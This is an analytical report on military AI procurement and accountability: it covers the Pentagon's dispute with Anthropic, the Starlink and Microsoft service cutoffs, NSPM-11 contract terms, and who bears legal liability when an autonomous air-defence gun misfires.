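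For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). No decision had become public by late November.

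The Pentagon has not softened its position. On 20 November its under secretary Emil Michael called Anthropic "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The limits he described are much broader than the two restrictions Lin found Anthropic had insisted on keeping.

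Anthropic did not switch Claude off during the dispute. The Pentagon ended the relationship but required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. American forces continued to use Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

### Withdrawing the service: Starlink and Microsoft

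A company that runs a service on its own equipment can stop it without access to the military's equipment. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is not an AI system, but Ukrainian forces have depended on it since 2022 for drones, artillery and headquarters software.

Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack Russia's fleet in Crimea lost their Starlink connection. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been active, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because SpaceX would have become complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account to match Musk's.

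The other event took place during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the south. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson. At least 100 terminals reportedly lost service. Troops lost communications and drones stopped sending pictures. A Ukrainian official said a plan to encircle Russian forces at Beryslav failed as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error.

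Refusing to extend a service is different from cutting off one that troops are already using, and the public evidence is firm only for the Crimean case. The crews could not have told the difference, because a terminal with no signal looks the same whether the company has limited where the service works, someone in California has ordered it cut off, or the Russians are jamming it. An officer who thinks it is jamming may move her antenna when she should be calling her government. The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it had contracted with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, but it did not publish the terms.

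Microsoft acted more deliberately when it withdrew services from an Israeli unit. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company began a review using its own business records, because it does not read customers' content. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, while its cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

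The unit had some warning, and the Guardian reported that the unit moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the August article. An Israeli official said that the cut-off would not damage operations. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the claim is plausible for stored recordings. A unit that lost a live targeting tool in the middle of an attack would have no time to prepare. The case also shows how little a cloud company may know about its customer's activities, since Microsoft acted only after journalists had described the use.

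### What NSPM-11 requires of contracts

The White House responded to the dispute with Anthropic partly through NSPM-11, its June 2026 memorandum against letting companies block, disable or secretly modify AI systems. The memorandum concerns what a company is able to do, so on a literal reading, a promise never to switch off a server would not be enough if the company still ran the server. An agency would need its own copy of the system or some technical barrier to interference by the company.

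The text is less clear about restrictions on use. It forbids a company to have the capability to "prevent use of" a system. A contractual ban like Anthropic's arguably isn't such a capability, because the force can still physically use the software, but training a model to refuse certain requests might be. It is also unclear whether government approval would allow a company to block use or only to modify the system.

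As far as the law permits, agencies must terminate contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, including contracts on which those companies are subcontractors. Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year for reasons such as operational need, but must report each one to the White House within 30 days. They had 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they could quickly bring in advanced models from several vendors. The memorandum contains no model contract clause and gives nobody a right to sue. Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

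A contract for a targeting tool could carry out the policy with terms like these:

- The government holds a working copy that runs on its own computers without a licence check by the company.
- The company installs no change until a named official approves it, and the units affected hear about it first.
- The last approved version stays at the base, ready to reinstall.
- The government owns the categories and thresholds and keeps the log of changes.
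- Before signing, the company lists the uses it forbids and the kinds of request its model is likely to refuse.
- If either side ends the contract, the service continues for a fixed period.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum separately. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, distinguishes who controls a deployed system from what it may lawfully do. In his view, the memorandum gives control to the government but leaves open whether companies, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits on use. He thinks Congress should set them.

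### Frozen versions, second suppliers and ownership

A frozen version is one that nobody may change for the length of an operation. This protects a commander from surprises and keeps her knowledge of its faults current. But if an enemy replaces a twentieth of its remaining old drones each month with types that the model has never seen, about 26 per cent of its drones (1 − 0.95⁶) will be new to the model after six months. A frozen system also keeps any security hole that the company has fixed in later versions. Freezing therefore suits an operation of days or weeks better than a whole war.

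Rollback means reinstalling the previous version when a new one turns out worse. It can be quick, but only if the base has stored the old version and the rest of the software still works with it. It also brings back the old version's faults. If an update fixed a security hole but made the classifier worse at spotting trucks, the commander has to choose between the security fix and the better classifier, unless the company delivers security fixes separately from new models.

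A second supplier protects against withdrawal if the two companies are unlikely to withdraw together. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of pulling out in a given year. If the decisions are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. But if half of each company's 5 per cent risk comes from an event that would drive out both, such as a scandal or the failure of a shared cloud service, the chance of losing both rises to about 2.6 per cent, roughly ten times as high. The second model also makes different mistakes, so much of what a unit has learned about when to trust the first would not apply after a hurried switch, and the unit would need to have practised with both.

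Government ownership gives the strongest protection, because a company cannot withdraw a model that the force owns outright. But the force then needs its own engineers to retrain the model, or must hire the company again. Owning the definitions, such as the list of what counts as a threat, is cheaper than owning the models and may be more useful to a commander. The force already has the officers and analysts needed to maintain such a list, and the list can stay the same when the force changes suppliers.

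Any of these remedies can also move control from a company to a distant government office without giving the commander any more of it.

### Letting a supplier refuse

Hegseth's objection to a company's "veto" is strongest during an operation. A company has not seen the intelligence, is not responsible for the troops and may be wrong about what is happening. Nobody elected Musk to decide how far a Ukrainian attack should go. A commander who has planned around a tool also needs to know that it will still be available in an hour.

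A supplier may still be right to refuse some uses. A company that has tested a model may know better than its customer that the model is not fit for a task. When Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, he was describing an operating limit, although he also had moral objections. If a manufacturer said that its missile failed in heavy rain, the Pentagon would probably welcome the warning. The Pentagon could still decide to fire the missile in the rain, which is roughly what "all lawful uses" would allow, but it would be unwise to punish the manufacturer for giving the warning.

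A refusal can also prevent harm that the customer's own supervisors have missed or accepted. Many people considered the use in the Microsoft case a serious abuse. "All lawful uses" offers less protection than it may seem to when the government also interprets the law. Companies can also choose not to work with the government. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped oversee its autonomous weapons policy, asks in his assessment with Nguyen how the United States benefits from depriving itself of a leading AI company's talent and technology.

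Much of the conflict is about timing. A company that states its limits before it signs gives the government a chance to buy elsewhere and commanders a chance to plan without the tool. A company that discovers an abuse later can stop accepting new work and give notice, as long as the contract sets a handover period. The hard case is when a company learns during the notice period that its software is helping to commit a crime. A contract that forced it to continue would involve its employees in the crime, but one that allowed it to stop at once would let it switch off the system, a power that NSPM-11 is meant to take away.

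## Who answers when something goes wrong

A company that knowingly supplies software for a crime may share the guilt for it. Deciding who should answer for a mistake is harder. Suppose the drone-defence gun at the air base fires one evening at a light civilian plane and kills the pilot and two passengers. The gun is in automatic mode, so nobody approves the shot. American forces run the base in a foreign country where they are fighting a war, and a company maintains the classifier.

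Several legal processes could follow, each with its own test.

| Process | Who may have to answer | What someone must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military discipline | Service members | A failure of duty, which can be simple neglect | Reprimand, loss of rank or pay, court-martial |
| Criminal law | Individuals, in or out of uniform | A crime, usually with intent or knowledge | Prison |
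| Civil liability | Mostly companies | That carelessness or a defective product caused the harm | Damages |
| State responsibility | The state | That conduct for which the state answers broke an international obligation | Compensation or an apology |

Discipline is the easiest to use because an officer's superiors can reprimand her for neglect without proving that she meant harm. But they can discipline only people in uniform, as the Uruzgan case showed, so the punishment may fall on whoever they can discipline. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a soldier who takes the blame for a complex system in which he had little say. She argues that such a soldier is not responsible for the decision. The Patriot tactical director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand may have been in this position.

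A state can be responsible even if no individual is found guilty. It answers for what its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders, and can also answer for contractors who act on its instructions or exercise governmental authority. The United States could not avoid a claim over the plane just because a company wrote the classifier. But a mistaken attack may not violate the law of war if the attacker took every feasible precaution. Few courts can hear a claim against a state without its consent, and armed forces often compensate families without admitting fault.

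The families would also find it hard to sue the United States in its own courts, because federal law keeps the government immune from claims that arise from combat or in a foreign country. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with a Harvard law clinic, found significant hurdles to holding anyone personally accountable under criminal or civil law for what fully autonomous weapons do.

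### The elements of command responsibility

Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for crimes that her subordinates commit. Its broadest form covers crimes the superior should have known about. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, traces this form to the US Supreme Court's decision on Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general of the Second World War, and notes that it has been controversial ever since. The best-known modern version is Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. The United States has not joined the treaty. For a military commander, the main elements are:

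1. **Superior and subordinate.** People under her authority commit a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
2. **Effective control.** She has the practical ability to prevent the crime or have the offenders punished. A title without this ability is not enough.
3. **Knowledge.** She knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to commit it.
4. **Failure to act.** She did not take the necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or stop the crime, or to refer it to investigators.

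The crime must also result from the commander's failure to control her forces properly. A captain who hears that her soldiers are beating prisoners and does nothing could be liable for later beatings, even if she never enters the cell.

### A machine as a subordinate

The case of the air-base gun does not meet the first element. A war crime requires a guilty state of mind, which a classifier does not have, so the gun has committed no crime that the commander failed to prevent.

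The commander is still subject to the law. *The Combatant's Stance* (Ohlin, 2016) cites two scholars who hold her accountable by treating the machine as a weapon. Christopher Toscano accepts that an autonomous weapon is not strictly a subordinate, but says that a commander keeps effective control over it, as she does over any other military equipment. Marco Sassóli thinks she is directly responsible. He compares her to a commander who tells a pilot to bomb a target that was described as a military headquarters but turns out to be a kindergarten.

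Sassóli's approach fits the gun better, but it can make a conviction harder. A prosecutor could rely on what the commander should have known if her soldiers had committed a crime, but if the gun is her weapon, the prosecutor normally has to prove what she intended or knew when she used it.

### A contracted engineer as a subordinate

An engineer can commit a crime, and his civilian contract does not settle whether the commander is responsible for it, because international courts also look at who had power in practice. The commander can keep him off the base and report him to investigators, but she cannot direct his work or punish him as she could a soldier.

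A prosecutor could argue that a commander has effective control over an engineer down the corridor because the commander can stop and report him. Corn's account of the law of war supports the opposite conclusion, because he treats subordination to responsible military command as the difference between members of the armed forces and civilians who support them. The prosecutor's argument is weaker still for a developer in Virginia, whom the commander may never have met. The developer's manager at the company is a more obvious superior. Article 28 also covers civilian superiors, but a prosecutor must show that they knew about the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it.

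An engineer who carelessly lowers a threshold has usually not committed a war crime, so the commander can't be liable for failing to prevent one.

### When ignorance excuses a commander

Whether a commander can plead technical ignorance depends on the charge. The Rome Statute's default rule, Article 30, requires intent and knowledge. A commander who honestly believed the gun would fire only at drones probably did not intend to attack a civilian plane. Even if she knew it might fire at one, the court may not convict her. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the judges in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, declined to extend liability to people who foresee a possible harm and accept the risk.

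The law on this point is less settled than that account suggests. Ohlin considered it open in 2016, partly because Article 30 allows exceptions and lawyers from different legal traditions understand "intent" differently. He cites a commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross that counts recklessness, but not ordinary carelessness, as enough for the war crime of wilfully attacking civilians. Leaving the gun in automatic mode could therefore be a crime if recklessness is enough, but not if the law requires more.

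Ignorance counts against a commander when she is judged by what she should have known, as in command responsibility, or by whether she neglected her duty, as is often the case in discipline. International courts have judged proportionality by what a "reasonable military commander" would have concluded. Pentagon policy calls for commanders to be trained on a system's capabilities and limitations, so one who skipped the training would struggle to argue that she acted as a reasonable commander would. But if her service never offered the training, the service is mostly to blame for the neglect.

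These rules could discourage a commander from asking questions. If she attends the briefing on the classifier's faults and then takes a risk, her attendance is evidence of what she knew. Missing the briefing would make it harder to convict her of a charge that requires knowledge, although judges might still infer that she knew. Her superiors could also punish her for not attending.

A commander who asked and got a false answer deserves more sympathy. Devitt argues that a commander can't decide freely enough to be morally responsible if someone withholds relevant information from her to suit an agenda.

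### Ohlin on reckless commanders

Ohlin wants to hold commanders criminally responsible in a way that fits what they did wrong. He starts with Adolf Eichmann, whom an Israeli court convicted for organising the murder of Jews through a large bureaucracy. The German jurist Claus Roxin used such cases to develop a theory that a person who controls a crime can be its perpetrator even if others carry it out. Ohlin argues that a commander who uses an autonomous weapon to murder civilians would be guilty in the same way, regardless of the machine's moral status.

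Ohlin expects such cases to be rare, and thinks that more often a commander will know that a weapon might break the law and use it anyway. In most national systems a reckless killing would be manslaughter or something similar, but international criminal law has no equivalent. Judges would have to either acquit the commander or convict her of the same war crime as someone who deliberately shot prisoners. Ohlin doesn't think a shorter sentence would solve this, because he believes the public should be able to tell from the name of an offence how serious it was.

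One remedy would be to convict the commander as an accomplice, but an accomplice has to help someone who commits the crime, and the only candidate for that role here is the machine. Ohlin therefore prefers a new, lesser offence of recklessly committing an international crime.

Ohlin himself raises the practical objection that the court's member states are unlikely to amend the statute this way. A deeper problem is that an offence based on a known risk covers only people who have been told about it. It would not cover a company that kept a test failure from the commander, unless prosecutors could charge the company's staff separately.

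### Corn on the officials who approve weapons

Corn would place responsibility on the official who approved the weapon. A field commander trains her soldiers and can shape how they behave, but she has almost no influence over how an autonomous weapon makes its choices. The people who buy and test the weapon have more influence over that.

Corn calls his proposal "procurement responsibility". If a weapon causes a violation of the law of war, and the review that cleared the weapon was objectively inadequate, the official who approved it would answer for the violation. Corn expects the threat of punishment to make officials cautious about approving weapons. He wants decision-makers rather than technicians or legal advisers to carry this responsibility, because they have the power to refuse approval.

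He concedes the main objection, which is that command responsibility depends on authority over subordinates, and procurement officials seldom command anyone. The current doctrine therefore cannot support his proposal, and states would have to create a new kind of liability. Updates are a further problem. Suppose an official approves version 3 of a classifier in January, and the gun is running version 9 when it hits the plane in October. It would be unfair to punish her for version 9 unless somebody had asked her to review it.

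Corn also expects experts to be able to "debug" an autonomous weapon with more certainty than anyone can have about a soldier. That is too optimistic for a classifier that makes mistakes even though its code has no bugs. Under his test, though, an official who relied entirely on the company's summary of its own testing would still be at fault.

### Programmers

Tim McFarland, a scholar of weapons law, and his co-author Tim McCormack ask whether developers of autonomous weapons could be liable for war crimes. In a passage quoted in Rethinking SLIC, they observe that highly autonomous weapons could partly or fully displace combat personnel from their traditional roles. Developers might then make choices that soldiers used to make, which raises the question of whether they should answer for them. According to Ohlin, McFarland and McCormack also think an operator may escape liability because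 he lacks effective control over such a weapon. The commander who called for the weapon would be on notice once it had behaved unlawfully.

In *Scapegoats!*, Seixas Nunes argues that designers and programmers should potentially be liable for war crimes their systems commit. He thinks other scholars have made scapegoats of commanders or the weapons themselves.

In *International criminal law and autonomous weapons*, Ahern (2015) calls it "overly simplistic" to assume that the programmer is liable because he set the machine's parameters. For example, one person may have labelled light planes as drones in a few training images, another may have chosen too few images taken at dusk, and a third may have set a low default threshold. Perhaps none of these errors alone would have made the gun fire, and nobody intended the result. McFarland and McCormack acknowledge that the person most responsible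 may be too hard to identify for a trial to begin. A prosecutor would also have to connect work done years earlier, perhaps in peacetime, to a crime in a particular war.

Marta Bo of the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, looks at programmers of both self-driving cars and weapons in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024). National law can punish a careless car programmer for negligent homicide, while a war crime usually requires more than carelessness. The Asser Institute's *In or out of control?* reports her concern that too much emphasis on criminal punishment could hold back technology that might reduce casualties. She thinks that civil liability, product liability, state responsibility or the criminal liability of companies will often be more suitable than prosecuting programmers.

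Bo's alternatives are weaker in war than on the road. A driver's family can sue a carmaker in an ordinary court, but the families of the people in the plane would face military secrecy, a foreign battlefield and the special defences that American courts allow contractors.

In a separate article, announced in the Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime*, Bo turns to people who could have stopped a weapon and did not. This is a more promising way to hold an operator at the air base responsible. If he watched the gun track a plane he recognised as civilian and did not press the stop button, a prosecutor could rely on what he knew at that moment, and nobody would have to understand the classifier.

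### Advance control directives

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes a written agreement made before an operation. She takes the idea from advance care directives, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. In her "advance control directive", a commander would specify what an autonomous system may do when events move too fast, or too slowly, for people to follow.

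The commander would first work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They could slow down a two-second engagement to discuss each choice, or speed up a long patrol to keep everyone's attention. The finished directive would describe the system, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out and the commander's view of acceptable risk. It would also require records for later review, and separate the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised.

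A directive for the air-base gun might say:

- Automatic fire is allowed only during a confirmed drone attack.
- The confidence threshold is 90 per cent.
- A person must approve any shot at an object with a wingspan of more than five metres.
- The company answers for the accuracy of its test results, and the commander for the choice of mode.

Under those terms, the gun should not have fired at the plane by itself. If it did, investigators would know which instruction had failed. In Devitt's view, the person who signs would need to know the system closely, while more senior commanders could rely on a summary but would still accept ultimate responsibility.

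Devitt herself raises the main objection. There is ample evidence that medical directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes and few conversations go deep enough to cover what later happens, and war is no easier to plan. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind, and that a commander could restrict it to functions that people can plan for. This is a good answer for a gun with four rules, but a directive signed after simulations with one version of a classifier is a much poorer guide to the next version. A hurried commander might also sign it without thinking hard about any of the scenarios.

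### Criminal charges against contractors

The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act lets American prosecutors charge some contracted engineers for conduct abroad. It applies to people who work for or accompany the armed forces overseas, if their conduct would be punishable by more than a year in prison in the United States. An engineer whose gross carelessness killed someone at the air base could face a manslaughter charge, which does not require proof of a war crime.

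Courts-martial can also try civilians who accompany a force in the field during a declared war or a contingency operation. In 2012 the highest military court upheld this power in the case of an Iraqi-Canadian interpreter. The power is less certain for American citizens, because the Supreme Court restricted courts-martial of civilians in the 1950s.

Neither route is designed for the developer in Virginia, who has not left the country. Ordinary federal law still makes it a crime for him to lie to the government about test results.

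### The government contractor defence

A company that an injured person sues may argue that it only did what the government wanted. The leading case is *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash in training, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward. The court held that a manufacturer has a defence against such a claim if:

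1. the government approved precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the supplier warned the government about dangers it knew of and the government did not.

*Boyle* used an air conditioner as a contrasting example. If the government specifies the cooling capacity but not how to build the machine, the manufacturer can meet both the contract and a state's safety rules, so it has no special defence.

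A classifier often resembles the air conditioner. The government may specify that it must detect 95 per cent of drones, but not the values of its millions of weights. The company could reply that an official approved the exact version that fired. A court would then have to decide whether an official who accepts a file of numbers that nobody can read has approved "precise specifications".

Other companies have relied on the combatant activities exception, which preserves the federal government's own immunity for combat in wartime. Some appeals courts extended it to contractors working within combat activities under military command. A forward-deployed engineer works inside the headquarters, so he could easily have fallen under that rule even if he had ignored instructions.

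### *Hencely v. Fluor*

The Supreme Court rejected that rule on 22 April 2026. The case began with a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan that killed five people and wounded 17. The bomber, a Taliban operative named Ahmad Nayeb, worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, which provided services at the base. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, confronted Nayeb before he could reach a larger crowd and suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries.

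The military was partly to blame for Nayeb's presence. It had required contractors to hire Afghans, and it cleared him although it knew of his past involvement with the Taliban. But the Army's investigators found Fluor primarily responsible. Nayeb built the bomb with tools that his supervisors had let him borrow, although he did not need them for his job. Fluor was supposed to escort him off the base after his shift but relied on a sign-out sheet, and he went undetected for nearly an hour.

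Hencely sued under South Carolina law. Lower courts dismissed the case because it arose from combat, but six U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that federal law does not displace such a claim when the government neither ordered nor authorised the contractor's conduct. A contractor does have a defence when it is sued for carrying out the government's own decision, as in *Yearsley* (1940), where a company had built dikes on the government's instructions.

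Justice Samuel Alito and two colleagues dissented. They feared that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military, so lawyers would question commanders and a jury would judge wartime decisions. This concern is serious for AI systems because a company trying to show that an officer approved a threshold may demand messages about enemy drones, the gun's weaknesses and the base's defences.

Hencely has not won damages. The Supreme Court sent the case back, and Fluor may argue that the government expressly or tacitly approved much of what the company did, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Refuses to Extend ‘Battlefield Preemption’ Defense to Conduct the Government Never Authorized* (2026). Congress could also change the rule. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service set out options ranging from restoring broad protection for contractors to denying them the combatant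 activities exception altogether.

### The commander ignored a known limit

In one version of the air-base strike, the commander has read in a test report that the classifier often mistakes light planes at dusk for large drones. The report's instructions require a person to approve each shot while civilian planes are flying, but the commander leaves the gun in automatic mode.

Her superiors have good grounds to discipline her, and a court-martial might consider manslaughter if she was grossly careless. A war-crimes conviction is much less likely, because she meant to hit drones. Ohlin's lesser offence would fill this gap. The company gave a warning, so the families would have a weak case against it. The United States may be responsible for failing to take a feasible precaution.

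Her reasons for using automatic mode still matter. If 20 drones were due in two minutes and her crew needed 15 seconds to check each one, it could have checked only eight in time. Automatic mode might then have been defensible, but not on a quiet evening when the crew had time to check every target.

### The engineer changed a threshold

In another version, the commander has approved a threshold of 90 per cent. When the crew complains that the gun is missing drones, the contracted engineer lowers the threshold to 70 without telling her. The classifier gives the plane a 78 per cent chance of being a drone, so the gun would not have fired at the approved setting.

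The commander did not know that the engineer had changed the weapon's threshold, and she may have had no reason to suspect it. Her superiors could still ask why one person could make that change without setting off an alert. The contracting officer can have the engineer removed, and prosecutors could charge him if he was grossly careless.

*Hencely* helps the families because the engineer departed from the approved setting. The company's best reply is that the crew's complaint amounted to tacit approval. If an officer had ordered him to enter 70, he would have been carrying out a government decision, and the company would have a much stronger defence. The families would still have to prove negligence, possibly under the law of the country where the plane crashed. The United States would probably also be responsible for the engineer's act, since he was adjusting one of its weapons on its behalf.

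### The company hid a test failure

Suppose instead that the company ran recordings of 200 light planes through the classifier, which identified 30 of them as drones. The company left this result out of its report to the government. An official approved the system, and the commander followed every limit she received.

She has done little wrong. Corn's proposal would turn attention to the official, who should perhaps have ordered independent tests with civilian aircraft. The company could not use the *Boyle* defence if it hid a danger that the government did not know about. Prosecutors would probably charge the managers with fraud or false statements, which are easier to prove than a war crime. They would need to find out who removed the result, since the engineer who ran the test may have reported it honestly to his manager.

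If the government's own review was poor, the United States might also be responsible to the country whose citizens died, and could then try to recover money from the company.

### Nobody could have foreseen the fault

In the hardest version, the plane's identification transmitter has failed and smoke from a burning fuel depot distorts its image. The classifier has passed thorough tests with each problem separately, but nobody thought to test them together. The commander, engineer and company have all done their jobs.

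In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) expects autonomous weapons to cause some disasters, such as the downing of a passenger jet, without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. She accepts that no one should be criminally liable in such cases. At present, the victims' families might get only a voluntary payment, because the United States may not have broken any rule. She proposes a system of "war torts" to provide accountability where criminal law cannot.

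Investigators should be slow to accept this explanation, since it suits everyone they interview, and another base may have reported a near miss in smoke the month before. Miller argues that the excuse also works only once. After a second crash in the same conditions, investigators would ask who received the first report and what they did with it.

### The records that would tell the versions apart

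From the runway, all four strikes look the same. Investigators would need different records to establish which one had happened.

| Version | Records | What they would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored limit | The warning and proof that she received it; a log of the gun's mode; that night's orders and threat reports | Whether she knew of the limit, and why automatic mode was on |
| Changed threshold | A settings log with names, times, and old and new values; the approved settings; messages between crew and engineer | Who entered 70, and whether an officer asked for it |
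| Hidden test failure | The company's complete test results; the report it sent; the official's approval and any government tests | What the company knew that the government did not |
| Unforeseeable fault | The exact model version; the sensor recordings; the list of conditions tested; incident reports from other units | Whether the fault recurs in a rerun, and whether anyone had seen it before |

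Australia's system of control for autonomous weapons requires an auditable trail of decisions, according to Devitt. The Army's early NGC2 prototype did not log what users did, and on a platform like that, the dispute over the threshold could come down to the engineer's word against the crew's. Even a log may not show who did what if everyone on the shift signs in with the same password.

A company that hid a test failure should not hold the only copy of the results. The government could require the company to deliver complete results automatically, before anyone there writes a summary.

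Investigators also need to know that the model they examine is the one the gun was using when it fired. When an official approves a version, a computer can calculate a hash from the file, a short code that will almost certainly be different if anyone changes even one weight. If the gun records its model's hash with each shot, investigators can compare that hash with the approved one. A match would prove that nobody had swapped the model, but not that the model was safe.

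After the strike, the commander will want the fault repaired before the gun fires again. The company may offer to install a corrected model the same night. Someone should first copy the old model, its settings and the sensor recordings, because the repair could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.
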